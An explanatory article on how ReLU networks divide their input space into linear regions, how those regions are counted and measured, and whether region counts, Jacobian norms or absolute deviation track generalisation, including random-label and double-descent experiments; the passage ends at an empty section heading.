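# Do the linear regions and decision boundaries of a trained neural network track how well it generalises?

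## How a network divides its input space and how the division is measured

A neural network is a function that takes an input, such as the 784 pixel values of a small grey image, passes it through a sequence of layers and returns an output, such as a score for each possible label. Each layer consists of units. A unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds the results and a constant (its bias), and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. According to *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues, 2025), the most widely used such function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. It is relu(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the outputs fit a set of examples with known labels.

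A network built from such units, a ReLU network, computes a continuous function made of flat pieces. It divides the input space into cells called linear regions. On each region the network is affine, which means that its output is a matrix times the input plus a constant. Theorists began counting these regions around 2013 to compare deep networks with shallow ones. Experimenters later measured them in trained networks to find out whether their number, size or shape is related to good performance on new data. Parallel work studies the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the predicted label changes. Definitions and counting methods differ enough between studies to change the counts.

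### From units to regions

A unit in the first layer computes relu(w·x + b), where x is the input, w the vector of weights and b the bias. The surface w·x + b = 0 separates the inputs for which the unit is on (positive output) from those for which it is off (zero output). This surface is a point if the input has one dimension, a line if it has two, and in general a hyperplane, a flat set with one dimension fewer than the input space. An input's activation pattern records which units are on for that input. All the inputs that share a pattern form an activation region.

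Fix the pattern and the nonlinearity disappears. A unit that is on hands its sum forward unchanged, and a unit that is off hands forward zero, so the ReLUs of layer i do the same as a diagonal matrix Dᵢ with a one for every unit that is on and a zero for every unit that is off. For a network with two hidden layers (layers between the input and the output) the output is

W₃D₂(W₂D₁(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃,

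which is affine in x with slope W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁. Humayun, Balestriero and colleagues (2023), in *SplineCam*, give the corresponding formula for any depth.

The regions are convex for much the same reason. As long as the earlier layers keep their pattern, the sum inside any unit is an affine function of the input. Keeping the unit on, or off, then imposes a single linear inequality, which confines x to one side of a hyperplane. An activation region is the intersection of all these half-spaces, so it is convex. Zhang and Wu (2020), in *Empirical Studies on the Properties of Linear Regions in Deep Neural Networks*, used three hidden layers of 1,024 units each on 784-pixel images. Each of their regions is the solution set of 4,640 inequalities, 3,072 from the units and 1,568 from the upper and lower limits on the pixel values.

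A first-layer unit divides the input space along a flat hyperplane. A deeper unit's boundary is flat only within each region formed by the earlier layers, and it may bend where it crosses one of their boundaries. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, call this boundary a bent hyperplane. It can also be in separate pieces, so that one unit switches on and off several times along a straight line.

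### One function, counted several ways

Take a network with one input and three hidden units that computes

f(x) = relu(x) − 2 relu(x − 1) + relu(x − 2).

The units switch on at 0, 1 and 2, and the function is a tent with its peak at x = 1.

| Inputs | Units that are on | f(x) |
|---|---|---|
| x below 0 | none | 0 |
| x from 0 to 1 | relu(x) | x |
| x from 1 to 2 | relu(x), relu(x − 1) | 2 − x |
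| x above 2 | all three | 0 |

There are four activation patterns and four linear regions. In the third row, for instance, the slope is 1 − 2 = −1 and the constant is 2, which gives 2 − x.

The network becomes a classifier if we label an input "yes" when f(x) is above 0.5 and "no" otherwise. Inputs between 0.5 and 1.5 then get the label "yes", and the rest get "no". A decision region is a connected set of inputs that receive the same label, so this classifier has three. Its decision boundary, where the label changes, consists of the points 0.5 and 1.5. Both points lie inside linear regions, because the function bends only at 0, 1 and 2.

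One count can also change without the other. Multiplying f by 0.4 lowers its peak to 0.4, so the answer is "no" everywhere and only one decision region remains. The four linear regions stay the same, because they depend on where f bends and not on how sharply it bends.

The number of activation regions can also rise when the function doesn't change. Adding relu(x − 3) − relu(x − 3) to f leaves the function the same because the two new units cancel. But both units switch on at x = 3, which splits the activation region above x = 2 into two. The network now has five activation regions but still only four linear regions.

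Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, found six non-equivalent definitions of a linear region in the literature. Some are based on the activation pattern and others on the function alone, and they differ on whether a region must be connected, convex or of full dimension. For f with the cancelling pair, the definitions based on patterns give five regions, and those based on connected pieces where the function is affine give four. The loosest definition doesn't require connectedness and gives three, because f is zero on both outer pieces. Stargalla and colleagues prove that the six counts always come in the same order, with activation regions at the top, and they show a network with two inputs and six hidden units whose count ranges from three to seven depending on the definition. The middle definition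 is the most useful for comparing experiments. It defines a linear region as a maximal connected set of inputs on which the network computes one affine function.

Much of the literature treats activation regions and linear regions as the same thing. This makes little difference for networks of ordinary width, since Hanin and Rolnick show that for generic weights most activation regions have their own slope. The exact cancellation described above happens only by coincidence. The two counts are more likely to differ because every unit in a later layer is off, so that switches in earlier layers no longer affect the output. Wang (2022), in *Estimation and Comparison of Linear Regions for ReLU Networks*, drew random weights for tiny networks with seven inputs and ten hidden units. When the ten units were arranged in five layers of two, the chance that the whole input space formed one linear region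 was quite high, regardless of the number of activation regions.

### Counting on lines and planes

Experimenters usually count only the regions that a slice of the input space, either a line or a plane, passes through. A typical line runs through the origin and a training image, and a typical plane runs through three training images with different labels. The region density is the count divided by the length or area of the slice. Activation regions are convex, so a straight line that leaves one never returns to it. The number of distinct activation patterns on a line is therefore one more than the number of points where the pattern changes.

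Counting regions by sampling takes little computation. The experimenter runs the network on closely spaced points of the slice, records the activation pattern at each, and counts the distinct patterns. This works for any architecture, but it misses regions that fall between the sample points, so the result is a lower bound. The error is largest for networks with the smallest regions, which tends to understate the differences between networks. A related method, the local complexity estimate, counts only the unit boundaries that cut a small neighbourhood of a data point.

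When a network's input is a single number, its regions can be counted exactly by working through the layers in order. *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam, 2017) gives an example with three units. The first layer computes a = relu(x) and b = relu(1 − x), and the second computes relu(4a + 2b − 3). The first layer cuts the line at 0 and 1. From left to right, the sum inside the second-layer unit is −1 − 2x, 2x − 1 and 4x − 3 on the three resulting intervals. These expressions are zero at −0.5, 0.5 and 0.75, but 0.75 lies outside its interval (x above 1), so it adds no cut. The second layer therefore adds two cuts, for a total of four cuts and five activation regions. If the second-layer unit is also the network's output, the function is zero from −0.5 to 0.5, so the cut at 0 has no effect and there are only four linear regions.

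The same idea works on a plane. Hanin and Rolnick keep a list of polygons and add the units one at a time. To see whether a unit cuts a polygon, they evaluate the unit's sum at the polygon's corners. If the signs differ, the unit cuts the polygon in two.

SplineCam, the program of Humayun and colleagues, computes the exact regions on a chosen plane for large networks. It starts from a polygon on the plane and draws the straight lines at which the first-layer units switch. It finds all the points where these lines meet each other or the polygon's edge, then treats the drawing as a graph and searches for the smallest closed loops, each of which encloses one region. For every region, it computes the affine function up to that layer, uses it to draw the next layer's switching lines inside the region, and repeats. After the last hidden layer, it draws the line at which the output changes sign,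 which is the exact decision boundary on the plane. With n lines in a polygon, computation grows roughly as n². For a network with a single hidden layer of 1,000 units and about 8,000 inputs, SplineCam found 132,000 regions in 134 seconds. For VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, it took about seven minutes to find 1,000 regions. In the VGG networks, the team replaced a pooling layer that takes maxima, which adds cuts of its own, with one that takes averages, so the exact partition is that of a slightly altered architecture.

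Humayun and colleagues rotated their planes at random around fixed points and found that the statistics varied little, so one plane may be enough to describe the space around a given point. This does not show that a plane through three training images describes the regions near other images. *SplineCam* is also limited to two-dimensional slices, and *On the Geometry of Deep Learning* (2024) lists an efficient extension to higher dimensions as future work.

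Even with one hidden layer, counting the linear regions in the full input space exactly means counting the cells that a set of hyperplanes cuts out of a high-dimensional space. Stargalla and colleagues prove that this is #P-hard under all six definitions. Roughly, it is as hard as counting the solutions of any puzzle whose solutions are easy to check, and nobody expects a fast algorithm for that. With two or more hidden layers, it is NP-hard even to decide whether a network has more than one linear region. For deeper networks, even estimating the count to within an exponential factor is intractable under standard assumptions. Exact full-space counts exist only for very small networks. Serra and colleagues, for example, used integer programming to count the regions of digit classifiers with 22 hidden units in total.

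### Size and shape

A count does not distinguish narrow regions from wide ones, so several studies also measure the regions themselves. The obvious measures are area on a planar slice and volume in the full input space. The average area on a fixed slice is the slice's area divided by the number of regions, so it gives the same information as the density. Volume in the full space would add information, but computing it exactly is also #P-hard.

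The inradius, which is the radius of the largest ball that fits inside a region, is much easier to compute. The distance from a point c to the hyperplane w·x + b = 0 is (w·c + b)/‖w‖ when c lies on the positive side. Zhang and Wu look for the centre c and the largest r such that c is at least r from every hyperplane bounding the region. This is a convex optimisation problem, which standard software solves in hundreds of dimensions without listing the region's corners. The inradius measures how narrow a region is. A long thin slab has a tiny inradius but may have a huge volume, and Zhang and Wu warn against taking a small inradius as proof of a small region.

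Humayun and colleagues measure how elongated a region is by its eccentricity, which is the largest distance between two corners divided by the smallest. A square has an eccentricity of about 1.4, and a rectangle ten times as long as it is wide has one of about 10. A single very short edge can make the value very large, and the averages they report run into the hundreds of millions. Another way to measure elongation is to fit a box around the region and compare the lengths of the box's sides.

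Another measure is the number of sides a region has, or faces in higher dimensions. In principle a region can have as many faces as the network has units. In *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Simple Polytopes*, Fan, Huang and colleagues (2023) estimate the number by shooting random rays from a point inside the region and recording which hyperplane each ray hits first, so they miss any face that no ray hits. They call a region simple if it has fewer faces than half the number of units, and they find that regions are simple both before and after training, although specially designed networks can have very complicated ones. On a plane, the number of sides is nearly useless for comparing networks, because when many straight lines cross a plane the cells have about four sides on average, whatever the lines are. Humayun and colleagues obtained an average of four for all four networks in one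 comparison, although the region counts differed by a factor of almost 90.

### How many regions there could be, and how many there are at the start

A network with N hidden units has at most 2^N activation patterns, so it can never have more than 2^N regions. For one hidden layer the exact maximum is known. If n hyperplanes lie in general position in a space of d dimensions, they cut it into

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

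cells, where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j things out of n. Three lines in a plane give 1 + 3 + 3 = 7.

Deep networks can have far more linear regions than shallow ones with the same number of units. Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, explain this by folding. Two ReLUs can compute |x| = relu(x) + relu(−x), which folds the negative half of the line onto the positive half. The next layer acts on both halves at once, so one cut in the folded line becomes two cuts in the original input. Each further layer can fold again, so the maximum number of regions grows exponentially with depth. With two inputs, their lower bound shows that three layers of ten units give at least 35,000 regions for some choice of weights, while a single layer of thirty units never gives more than 466. The advantage depends on having few inputs.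 Serra and colleagues prove that the shallow network has the higher maximum when there are at least as many inputs as hidden units.

These results concern the best possible weights, whereas Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, studied ordinary ones. They prove that at initialisation, when the weights and biases are still random, the average number of regions along a line segment is proportional to the segment's length times the number of units. Depth has little separate effect, because a unit switches only where its incoming signal crosses a threshold set by its bias. With sensibly scaled random weights, the signal changes at a moderate rate and does not cross a random threshold many times, so each unit adds a roughly constant number of cuts. Exponentially many cuts would require the folds of successive layers to line up. Hanin and Rolnick illustrate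 this with a known construction that produces a sawtooth with 2^n teeth from 3n + 4 units. Adding a little random noise to the weights destroys most of the teeth.

Their measurements agree closely with the theory. At initialisation, in networks for MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the number of regions along a line through the origin and a training image was close to the number of hidden units. A network with 96 hidden units would therefore have about 96 regions on such a line, while the general upper limit is 2^96, or about 8 × 10^28. On a plane, the expected number is about half the square of the number of units, which is 4,608 for the same network. A network with one hidden layer of 96 units would have at most 4,657 regions on a plane.

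The result concerns only lines, planes and other spaces with few dimensions compared with the number of units. A network can have few regions on such a slice and still have a very large number in the whole input space. In the full 784-dimensional space of MNIST images, for example, a single layer of 96 units in general position has all 2^96 possible regions, and the upper bound that Hanin and Rolnick prove for deeper networks with 96 units is also 2^96.

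This result complicates comparisons between trained networks. Before training, the region count on a slice is nearly a measure of how many units the network has, so networks of different sizes start with large differences in region count that have nothing to do with what they learn.

### What the counts are supposed to predict

Performance on new data can be measured in several ways, which can rank networks differently. Test accuracy is the share of correct answers on examples not used in training. The generalisation gap is the test error minus the training error. A network with 1% training error and 9% test error has the same gap, 8 percentage points, as one with 40% and 48%, but the first has a test accuracy of 91% and the second 52%.

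Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the network still classifies correctly after an attack, an algorithm that searches within a fixed bound for a change to the input that causes a misclassification. A stronger attack might find more errors, so the figure is an upper estimate. Region geometry is intuitively linked to robust accuracy. Hanin and Rolnick show that the average distance from an input to the nearest region boundary is at least a constant divided by the number of units, and they suggest that two inputs closer together than this will probably get the same label. This isn't guaranteed, because a label can change in the middle of a linear region, as it does for the tent function.

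Representation quality is measured for networks that serve as a starting point for other tasks. The experimenter freezes the network, trains a simple classifier on one layer's output for each input, and uses the classifier's accuracy as the score.

To relate geometry to performance, researchers usually train several networks, measure two quantities for each, such as region density and test accuracy, and compute the correlation between them across the networks. The Pearson coefficient r is 1 if the points lie exactly on a rising straight line, −1 if they lie exactly on a falling one, and near 0 if there is no linear trend. Its square is the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line fit to the other accounts for, so an r of 0.7 leaves about half of the variation unexplained. Rank correlation coefficients use the order of the values instead of the values themselves, so they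 detect any trend that consistently rises or falls, even if it is curved.

The correlation coefficient depends on which networks are in the collection and can change completely with a different one. Suppose half of the networks are narrow and half are wide, and the wide ones are more accurate. The wide ones also have more regions because they have more units. Region count and accuracy will then be highly correlated across the whole collection, even if they are unrelated among networks of equal width. Width is a confound in this case, a factor that affects both quantities. Learning rate, dataset and training method can also be confounds.

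There are two opposing intuitions about whether the correlation should be positive or negative. The older one is that more regions mean more expressive power. A curved boundary needs many flat pieces to approximate it, and Montúfar and colleagues treat the number of regions a model can produce as a measure of its flexibility. In their illustration, a network with two layers of ten units follows a curved class boundary with more pieces, and more accurately, than one with a single layer of twenty. On this view, a network with too few regions cannot fit the task, and accuracy should rise with the number of regions.

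The opposite intuition is that fewer regions mean a simpler function. Huchette and colleagues state the general principle that when two models fit the training data equally well, the simpler one is less likely to overfit, or match accidents of the training set that do not recur in new data. Fan and colleagues apply this principle to geometry, taking few regions with few faces as a sign that a network has a built-in preference for simple functions. They add that a low count alone would not establish this, because a few regions could still have bizarre shapes.

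The two views conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different counts. Expressive power concerns the largest number of regions an architecture allows over all possible weights, while simplicity concerns the number in one trained network. An architecture with an enormous maximum can produce trained networks with modest counts, and counts are nearly always modest at initialisation, at least on slices. The case for simplicity also depends on comparing networks that fit the training data equally well, because a network that gives the same output for every input has one linear region and practically no generalisation gap, but is no more accurate than guessing.

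## Region counts in networks that learn true labels and random labels

A large enough network can reach 100% training accuracy whether its training images have correct labels or random ones. With correct labels, it can learn features that the images of a class share, which also help it classify new images. With random labels, it can only memorise the label of each image, so its answers on new images are no better than guesses. Researchers can therefore compare two networks that have the same architecture and training accuracy but differ as much as possible in how well they generalise. If region counts track generalisation, they should differ clearly between these two networks.

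Memorising random labels should take more regions than learning true ones. Images that look alike often get different random labels, so the output has to rise and fall many times between them, and a piecewise-affine function can change slope only at the boundary between regions. Hanin and Rolnick therefore chose memorisation tasks to see how far the count would rise when extra regions were useful.

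### Adding noise to the labels

Their network had three hidden layers of 32 units each. They trained it on MNIST with varying fractions of the labels replaced by random ones. They counted activation regions along 100 lines, each through the origin and a random MNIST image, and averaged the counts over the lines and 40 training runs.

The count starts close to the number of units, and it stayed close to 96 throughout training, whatever the share of random labels. As expected, networks that had memorised more labels ended with slightly more regions, but the count never changed by more than a small constant factor. Network size has a larger effect, since doubling the width of every layer would double the starting count. To tell from the count whether a network had memorised its training set, one would need to compare it with a network of the same size trained on true labels.

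The choice of lines may hide part of the effect. A line through the origin and one training image will usually miss all the other training images, so the output can rise and fall between images without doing so on the line. A second experiment by Hanin and Rolnick avoids this problem because its input space is a plane, and the count covers all of it. They scattered random points on the plane, gave each a random yes-or-no label, and trained the same architecture, now with two inputs, for 2,000 epochs (passes through the training data). The number of regions started near the expected 4,608 and rose during training, and it rose more when the network memorised more points. Training failed altogether with the largest set of points.

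They repeated the task with 5,000 points and several learning rates, and the number of regions never exceeded a small multiple of its starting value. At a given training accuracy, networks that started with larger weights had more regions, so two networks can fit the same data equally well but have different region counts because of the scale of their initial weights.

These experiments relate the number of regions to training accuracy, not test accuracy. They show that memorising adds a few regions, but not whether, among networks that have all learned a real task, those with fewer regions do better on new data.

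### Why the count changes so little

A unit with random weights adds few cuts to a line because the slope of its weighted sum z limits how many times z crosses the threshold set by its bias.

If z rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 along a line segment, its graph travels a vertical distance of 2 and crosses every threshold between 0 and 1 twice. In general, the number of crossings, integrated over all thresholds, equals the total vertical distance travelled, which is the integral of |z′(x)| along the segment. If the threshold is random and its probability density never exceeds a constant C, the expected number of crossings is at most C times that distance.

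For an input space with d dimensions and a network with N units, where N is at least d, Hanin and Rolnick prove that the average number of activation regions per unit of volume is at most

(T·N)^d / d!

on sufficiently large cubes. The constant T depends on how steep the units' sums are and how tightly their biases cluster. Depth doesn't appear in the formula, although it can affect the steepness.

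Training could produce many more regions by making z swing across a large range, so that almost any threshold is crossed many times, but this needs very large slopes. It could also keep the swings small and place each bias exactly where they overlap, which needs close coordination between units. Hanin and Rolnick suggest that gradient-based training has difficulty finding either solution.

Their theorem allows the weights to depend on one another, as they do after training, so it also covers trained networks as long as T stays moderate. They acknowledge that nothing guarantees this. The theory explains the number of regions at the start of training and makes it plausible that the number stays nearly constant afterwards, but the evidence for trained networks is experimental.

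ReLU networks can also have high region counts. Milkert, Hyde and Laine (2023), in *Compelling ReLU Networks to Exhibit Exponentially Many Linear Regions at Initialization*, restrict the weights so that a network of depth d starts with exactly 2^d linear regions and keeps them throughout training. On convex functions of one variable, their networks were several orders of magnitude more accurate than randomly initialised ones. So extra regions can be very useful, at least for approximating a smooth curve.

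### How many pieces, and how steep each piece is

The region count does not depend on the slopes of the pieces, as the rescaled tent function shows. A network could therefore memorise by making its pieces steeper instead of adding more. If two training images with different labels lie a distance r apart, the output has to change by at least some amount s between them, so its average slope between them is at least s/r. The closer the images are, the steeper the function has to be, and a single affine piece can be as steep as necessary.

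Novak, Bahri and colleagues measured the two properties separately in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (2018), a year before Hanin and Rolnick's experiments. They said that nobody had yet studied region counts in trained networks.

Novak and colleagues measure steepness by the Jacobian norm. The Jacobian J is a table of derivatives whose entry J_ij is the rate at which output i changes with pixel j. Its norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Adding independent random noise of small variance ε to every pixel produces an expected squared change in the output of about ε‖J‖². They average the norm over test images, which doesn't require the images' labels.

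To measure the number of pieces, they count transitions, the points where a unit switches on or off, along a closed path. They make the path by shifting a test image sideways step by step until it is back where it began, then filling in the path between the steps. Unlike a line through the origin, this path stays close to realistic images. A line through the origin was also unsuitable because their networks had no biases. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying all of an image's pixels by a positive number doesn't change which units are on, so a line through the origin passes through only two activation regions.

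The Jacobian norm also depends on the network's confidence, because Novak and colleagues compute it after the softmax, the function that turns a classifier's scores into probabilities. Within a linear region, the scores have a constant slope, but the slope of the probabilities varies. With two classes, the slope of the probability p is p(1 − p) times the slope of the difference between the scores. If that difference has a slope of 10, the probability has a slope of 2.5 where p = 0.5 and only about 0.01 where p = 0.999. A low Jacobian norm can therefore mean that the pieces are shallow or that the network is confident. The norm for the raw scores, which measures the slope of the pieces directly, predicted test performance less well.

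### The two measures compared

In their main experiment, Novak and colleagues trained 335,671 fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of small colour photographs in 10 and 100 classes. They drew the settings at random, with widths from 1 to 65,536 units, depths from 2 to 65 layers, five kinds of unit, five optimisers, and either true or random labels. A smaller experiment varied width, depth and kind of unit under one training procedure. Except in the comparison that involved data augmentation, they kept only networks that fitted their training data perfectly or almost perfectly. When training error is zero, the generalisation gap equals the test error.

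They first compared pairs of networks that shared every setting except one.

| Change within the pair | Generalisation gap | Jacobian norm | Transitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels to true labels | Falls | Falls | Fall |
| No data augmentation to data augmentation | Falls | Falls | Fall |
| HardSigmoid units to ReLU units | Falls | Falls | Fall |
| Full-batch to mini-batch training | Falls | Falls | Do not follow the gap |

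A HardSigmoid unit's output rises linearly from 0 to 1 and is flat on either side. Full-batch training uses the whole training set for every weight update, while mini-batch training uses a small sample each time.

Both measures distinguish networks trained on true labels from those trained on random labels, provided that the networks are otherwise alike. The result for transitions agrees with the small increase that Hanin and Rolnick found, but it was measured along a different kind of path and in networks of many more shapes and sizes.

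For data augmentation, Novak and colleagues shifted each training image at random by up to four pixels in each direction and flipped half of the images. Few of the augmented networks reached 100% training accuracy, because they were rarely trained on the original images. That alone could shrink the gap between training and test accuracy, so Novak and colleagues checked that every augmented network also had a higher test accuracy than its partner trained without augmentation. Another complication affects only the transitions, which are counted along a path of shifted images like those used to train the augmented networks. These networks may have fewer transitions on that path more because they were trained on shifted images than because they learned a simpler function overall.

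The two measures give different results when the networks differ in size. Across all the settings, the Jacobian norm rose with the generalisation gap on all four datasets that Novak and colleagues used (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing). Transitions showed no general relationship with the gap, either in 2,160 networks for CIFAR-10 or in 2,097 for CIFAR-100, because larger networks have more units to switch and also tended to generalise better. The best network had about 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest one that could fit the data, so a raw count would have ranked it among the most complex.

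Novak and colleagues show the relationship between the Jacobian norm and generalisation in scatter plots without correlation coefficients, so its strength is hard to judge. Some of the correlation across networks could also come from network size affecting both quantities. They note that large networks tend to end up less sensitive to their inputs, and conjecture that a small network may need extreme weights to fit all the data, while a large one has many less extreme solutions. The paired comparisons are better evidence on this point because both networks in a pair are the same size.

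The Jacobian norm at a single test image also depends on the network's confidence. Novak and colleagues show that the part of the Jacobian for the correct class is roughly proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability the network gives to that class. This is largest at p = 0.5 and close to zero when the network is confidently right or confidently wrong. In their data, most of the images with the highest norms were misclassified, but some misclassified images had norms many orders of magnitude below those of correctly classified ones. The norm is therefore more useful as an average over a test set than as a warning about a single image.

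### Near the training data

The results also depend on where one measures. Novak and colleagues trained a 20-layer MNIST network 128 times and measured the Jacobian norm and the density of transitions along ellipses in the input space. On an ellipse through three training images, both dropped sharply near each image. On random ellipses at about the same distance from the origin, both stayed level. A count over a long line or a whole plane averages over these differences.

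In *Bounding the Number of Linear Regions in Local Area for Neural Networks*, Zhu, Lin and Tang (2020) computed an upper bound on the number of regions in a small ball around a point. Their small networks distinguished the digit 0 from the digit 4 in images shrunk to 6 × 6 pixels. The bound around training images fell during the first several epochs and then rose. Hanin and Rolnick saw a similar dip and recovery on planes during ordinary MNIST training. Zhu and colleagues also found more regions around training images than around random ones, the opposite of the result for the ellipses. The ellipses are the more convincing comparison, because the random images, with pixels drawn evenly from a range of grey values, are probably brighter than digits on a black background and so lie farther from the origin, where boundaries tend to be sparser. An upper bound may also exceed the true count by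 more in some places than in others.

In *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why* (2024), local complexity around training points rose and then fell, and both changes came later when the network had more randomly labelled digits to memorise.

### Later work on steepness

Research on the slope measure continued with other architectures. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2022), in *Why neural networks find simple solutions*, define geometric complexity as the average squared Jacobian norm of the raw scores over the training images. For a ReLU network this is

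Σᵢ (nᵢ/n)‖Aᵢ‖²,

where Aᵢ is the slope matrix of linear region i and nᵢ is the number of the n training images that lie in it. The number of regions has no effect of its own. Cutting a region in two without changing the slope leaves the sum the same, and regions without training images contribute nothing.

One result from Dherin and colleagues seems to contradict the experiments with random labels. As they increased the share of noisy labels, geometric complexity fell in a fully connected network on MNIST and in ResNet18, a standard 18-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10. The likely explanation is that these networks hadn't memorised the wrong labels, whereas Novak and colleagues kept only networks that had fitted every random label. Dherin and colleagues treat label noise as a form of regularisation, which discourages a network from fitting its data too closely. A network that hasn't memorised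 the wrong labels does best by giving less extreme scores, which need less slope. If this is right, the slope rises when a network memorises noise, not simply because the labels contain some.

Dherin and colleagues also added geometric complexity to the training loss to penalise steep pieces. With a stronger penalty, geometric complexity fell and test accuracy rose, for both the MNIST network and ResNet18. The penalty may have changed other things as well, but this is more direct evidence than a correlation. *Penalizing Localized Dirichlet Energies in Low Rank Tensor Products* (2026) cites the original correlation as support for a link between this kind of complexity and generalisation. When Dherin and colleagues made ResNet18 wider step by step, its geometric complexity rose and fell with its test loss, whereas the number of units, which largely sets the region count on a slice before training,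 kept rising.

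## Region density and test error as networks get wider

When Dherin and colleagues widened ResNet18, its test loss rose to a peak and then fell, a pattern known as double descent. In double descent, test error first follows the U-shaped curve once expected across all model sizes, falling as models stop underfitting and then rising as they overfit. It peaks near the interpolation threshold, the size at which a model can just fit its whole training set, and falls again as the model grows further.

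Varying width is a demanding test of whether region density tracks generalisation. Wider networks start training with more linear regions, and unless training reverses this, the count keeps rising with width while test error falls, rises and falls again.

### Why the error peaks

A straight line has two parameters, exactly enough to fit two points. Suppose the true value is 0 everywhere, but noise turns the labels at x = 1 and x = 1.1 into 0.1 and −0.1. The only line that fits both labels has a slope of −2 and predicts −1.9 at x = 2. With twenty points, the line could not fit every label, and the noise would mostly average out. With more parameters than points, many functions fit the labels exactly, and training can find one with small weights.

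In simulations from *Memorizing without overfitting* (2020), test error rose sharply at the threshold where the number of parameters matched the number of training points. This happened both in linear regression and in a two-layer network whose first layer stayed fixed at random values. *Phenomenology of Double Descent in Finite-Width Neural Networks* (2022) traces the peak to the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. At the threshold, the Hessian's smallest non-zero eigenvalue approaches zero, so the weights can move a long way in some direction while the training loss barely changes, and noise in the labels can push them very far. For squared error with K outputs and n training points, the threshold lies near Kn parameters.

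A suitable amount of regularisation keeps that eigenvalue away from zero and weakens or removes the double descent peak. According to *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), theorists can derive the double descent curve rigorously for linear regression and a few related models, but they still lack a complete theory.

### Stepping from boundary to boundary

In *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?*, Gamba, Chmielewski-Anders and colleagues (2022) compared region density with test error across this curve. Sampling can't give exact region counts in convolutional networks, so they wrote an algorithm that computes the distance to the next region boundary.

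Let x be the current point and d the direction of travel. After a step λ, the sum inside a first-layer unit is w·(x + λd) + b, which reaches zero at

λ = −(w·x + b) / (w·d).

A negative λ means the boundary lies behind x. For the second layer, the algorithm passes x and d through the first layer with its units held on or off as they are at x. It applies the biases to x but not to d. The same formula then gives λ for each second-layer unit, and the algorithm does the same for each later layer. The smallest positive λ from any layer is the distance to the nearest boundary. The algorithm moves there, updates the activation pattern, and repeats the search until it reaches the region that contains the end point.

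The three-unit network of Serra and colleagues has first-layer units a = relu(x) and b = relu(1 − x) and a second-layer unit relu(4a + 2b − 3). From x = 0.2, the signed distance λ to a unit's boundary, positive to the right, is −0.2 for a and 0.8 for b. The sum inside the second-layer unit is −0.6 and rises by 2 per unit of x, which gives λ = 0.3. The nearest boundary to the right is therefore at x = 0.5. The next is at x = 1, and there are none after that.

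Each step takes one pass through the network and gives the length of the region crossed. To avoid getting stuck on a boundary, the algorithm always moves at least a millionth of a unit. About 2% of the regions it found were that length or shorter, so it may have skipped a few tiny ones.

Gamba and colleagues counted linear regions along 1,024 closed paths near the training data. Each path connects eight shifted copies of a training image with straight lines, and the shifts follow a circle with a radius of four pixels. The paths are much like those of Novak and colleagues. Gamba and colleagues call the number of regions on a path its density, without dividing by the path's length. Dividing would not change the comparisons between networks, because every network gets the same paths.

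### Absolute deviation

Their second measure is how far the network's output departs from a straight line between the two ends of a segment. For a segment from x₀ to x₁, with d = x₁ − x₀, the straight line for output k is

aₖ(t) = fₖ(x₀) + t(fₖ(x₁) − fₖ(x₀)),

where t runs from 0 to 1. The absolute deviation is the area between this line and the output:

‖d‖ ∫₀¹ |fₖ(x₀ + td) − aₖ(t)| dt.

The output is affine on each region, so the integral splits into simple pieces that have exact solutions. Gamba and colleagues then combine the values for all the outputs into one number, the square root of the sum of their squares.

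The tent function is zero at x = 0 and x = 2, so the straight line between those endpoints is zero throughout, and the absolute deviation is the area of the triangle, which is 1. Unlike the number of activation regions, the deviation is proportional to the tent's height and does not change when a cancelling pair of units is added. It also differs from the Jacobian norm, because a steep straight line has a large slope but no deviation.

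One weakness of absolute deviation is that it depends on the scale of the scores. Multiplying all of a network's scores by ten multiplies its deviation by ten but changes none of its predicted labels. A difference in deviation between two networks may therefore come partly from the size of their scores, not only from how much their functions bend.

### What happened as ResNet18 grew

In their main experiment, Gamba and colleagues trained ResNet18s with base widths of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 24, 32 and 64 on CIFAR-10 with 20% of the labels corrupted. The base width is the number of channels in the first group of layers, and the standard network has 64. They trained each network for 400 epochs without data augmentation or explicit regularisation, and averaged the results over three random seeds, which set the initial weights and the order of the training images.

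| Base width | Training error | Test error | Absolute deviation | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | Falls, but stays above 30% | Falls | Low | Rises |
| 4 to 16 | Falls to zero | Rises to its peak | Rises to its peak | Rises |
| 16 to 64 | Zero | Falls | Falls | Rises |

In the widest networks, Gamba and colleagues counted hundreds of thousands of regions on a typical path. Density kept rising with width, so it could not distinguish the networks that overfitted the noise from the larger ones that fitted the same noise but did better on new images. Absolute deviation could distinguish them because it peaked at width 16. This peak fits the explanation for double descent, since a network barely large enough to memorise the wrong labels can do so in only a few ways, and its function may have to bend sharply. Later researchers found that decision regions are also most fragmented near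 the threshold.

The steady rise in density is unsurprising because the widest network has 64 times as many units as the narrowest. Density per unit would be a fairer measure of what training does to the regions, but a practitioner who compares raw counts across widths would still misjudge which networks generalise better.

Absolute deviation doesn't follow test error along the whole curve either. The narrowest networks have low deviation because they have not fitted the data, and their test error is still falling as width increases. Low deviation suggests good generalisation only among networks that have fitted the training set. The evidence comes from one architecture, one dataset and one level of label noise, and the match between the curves was judged by eye, without a correlation coefficient.

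### The same comparison at a fixed size

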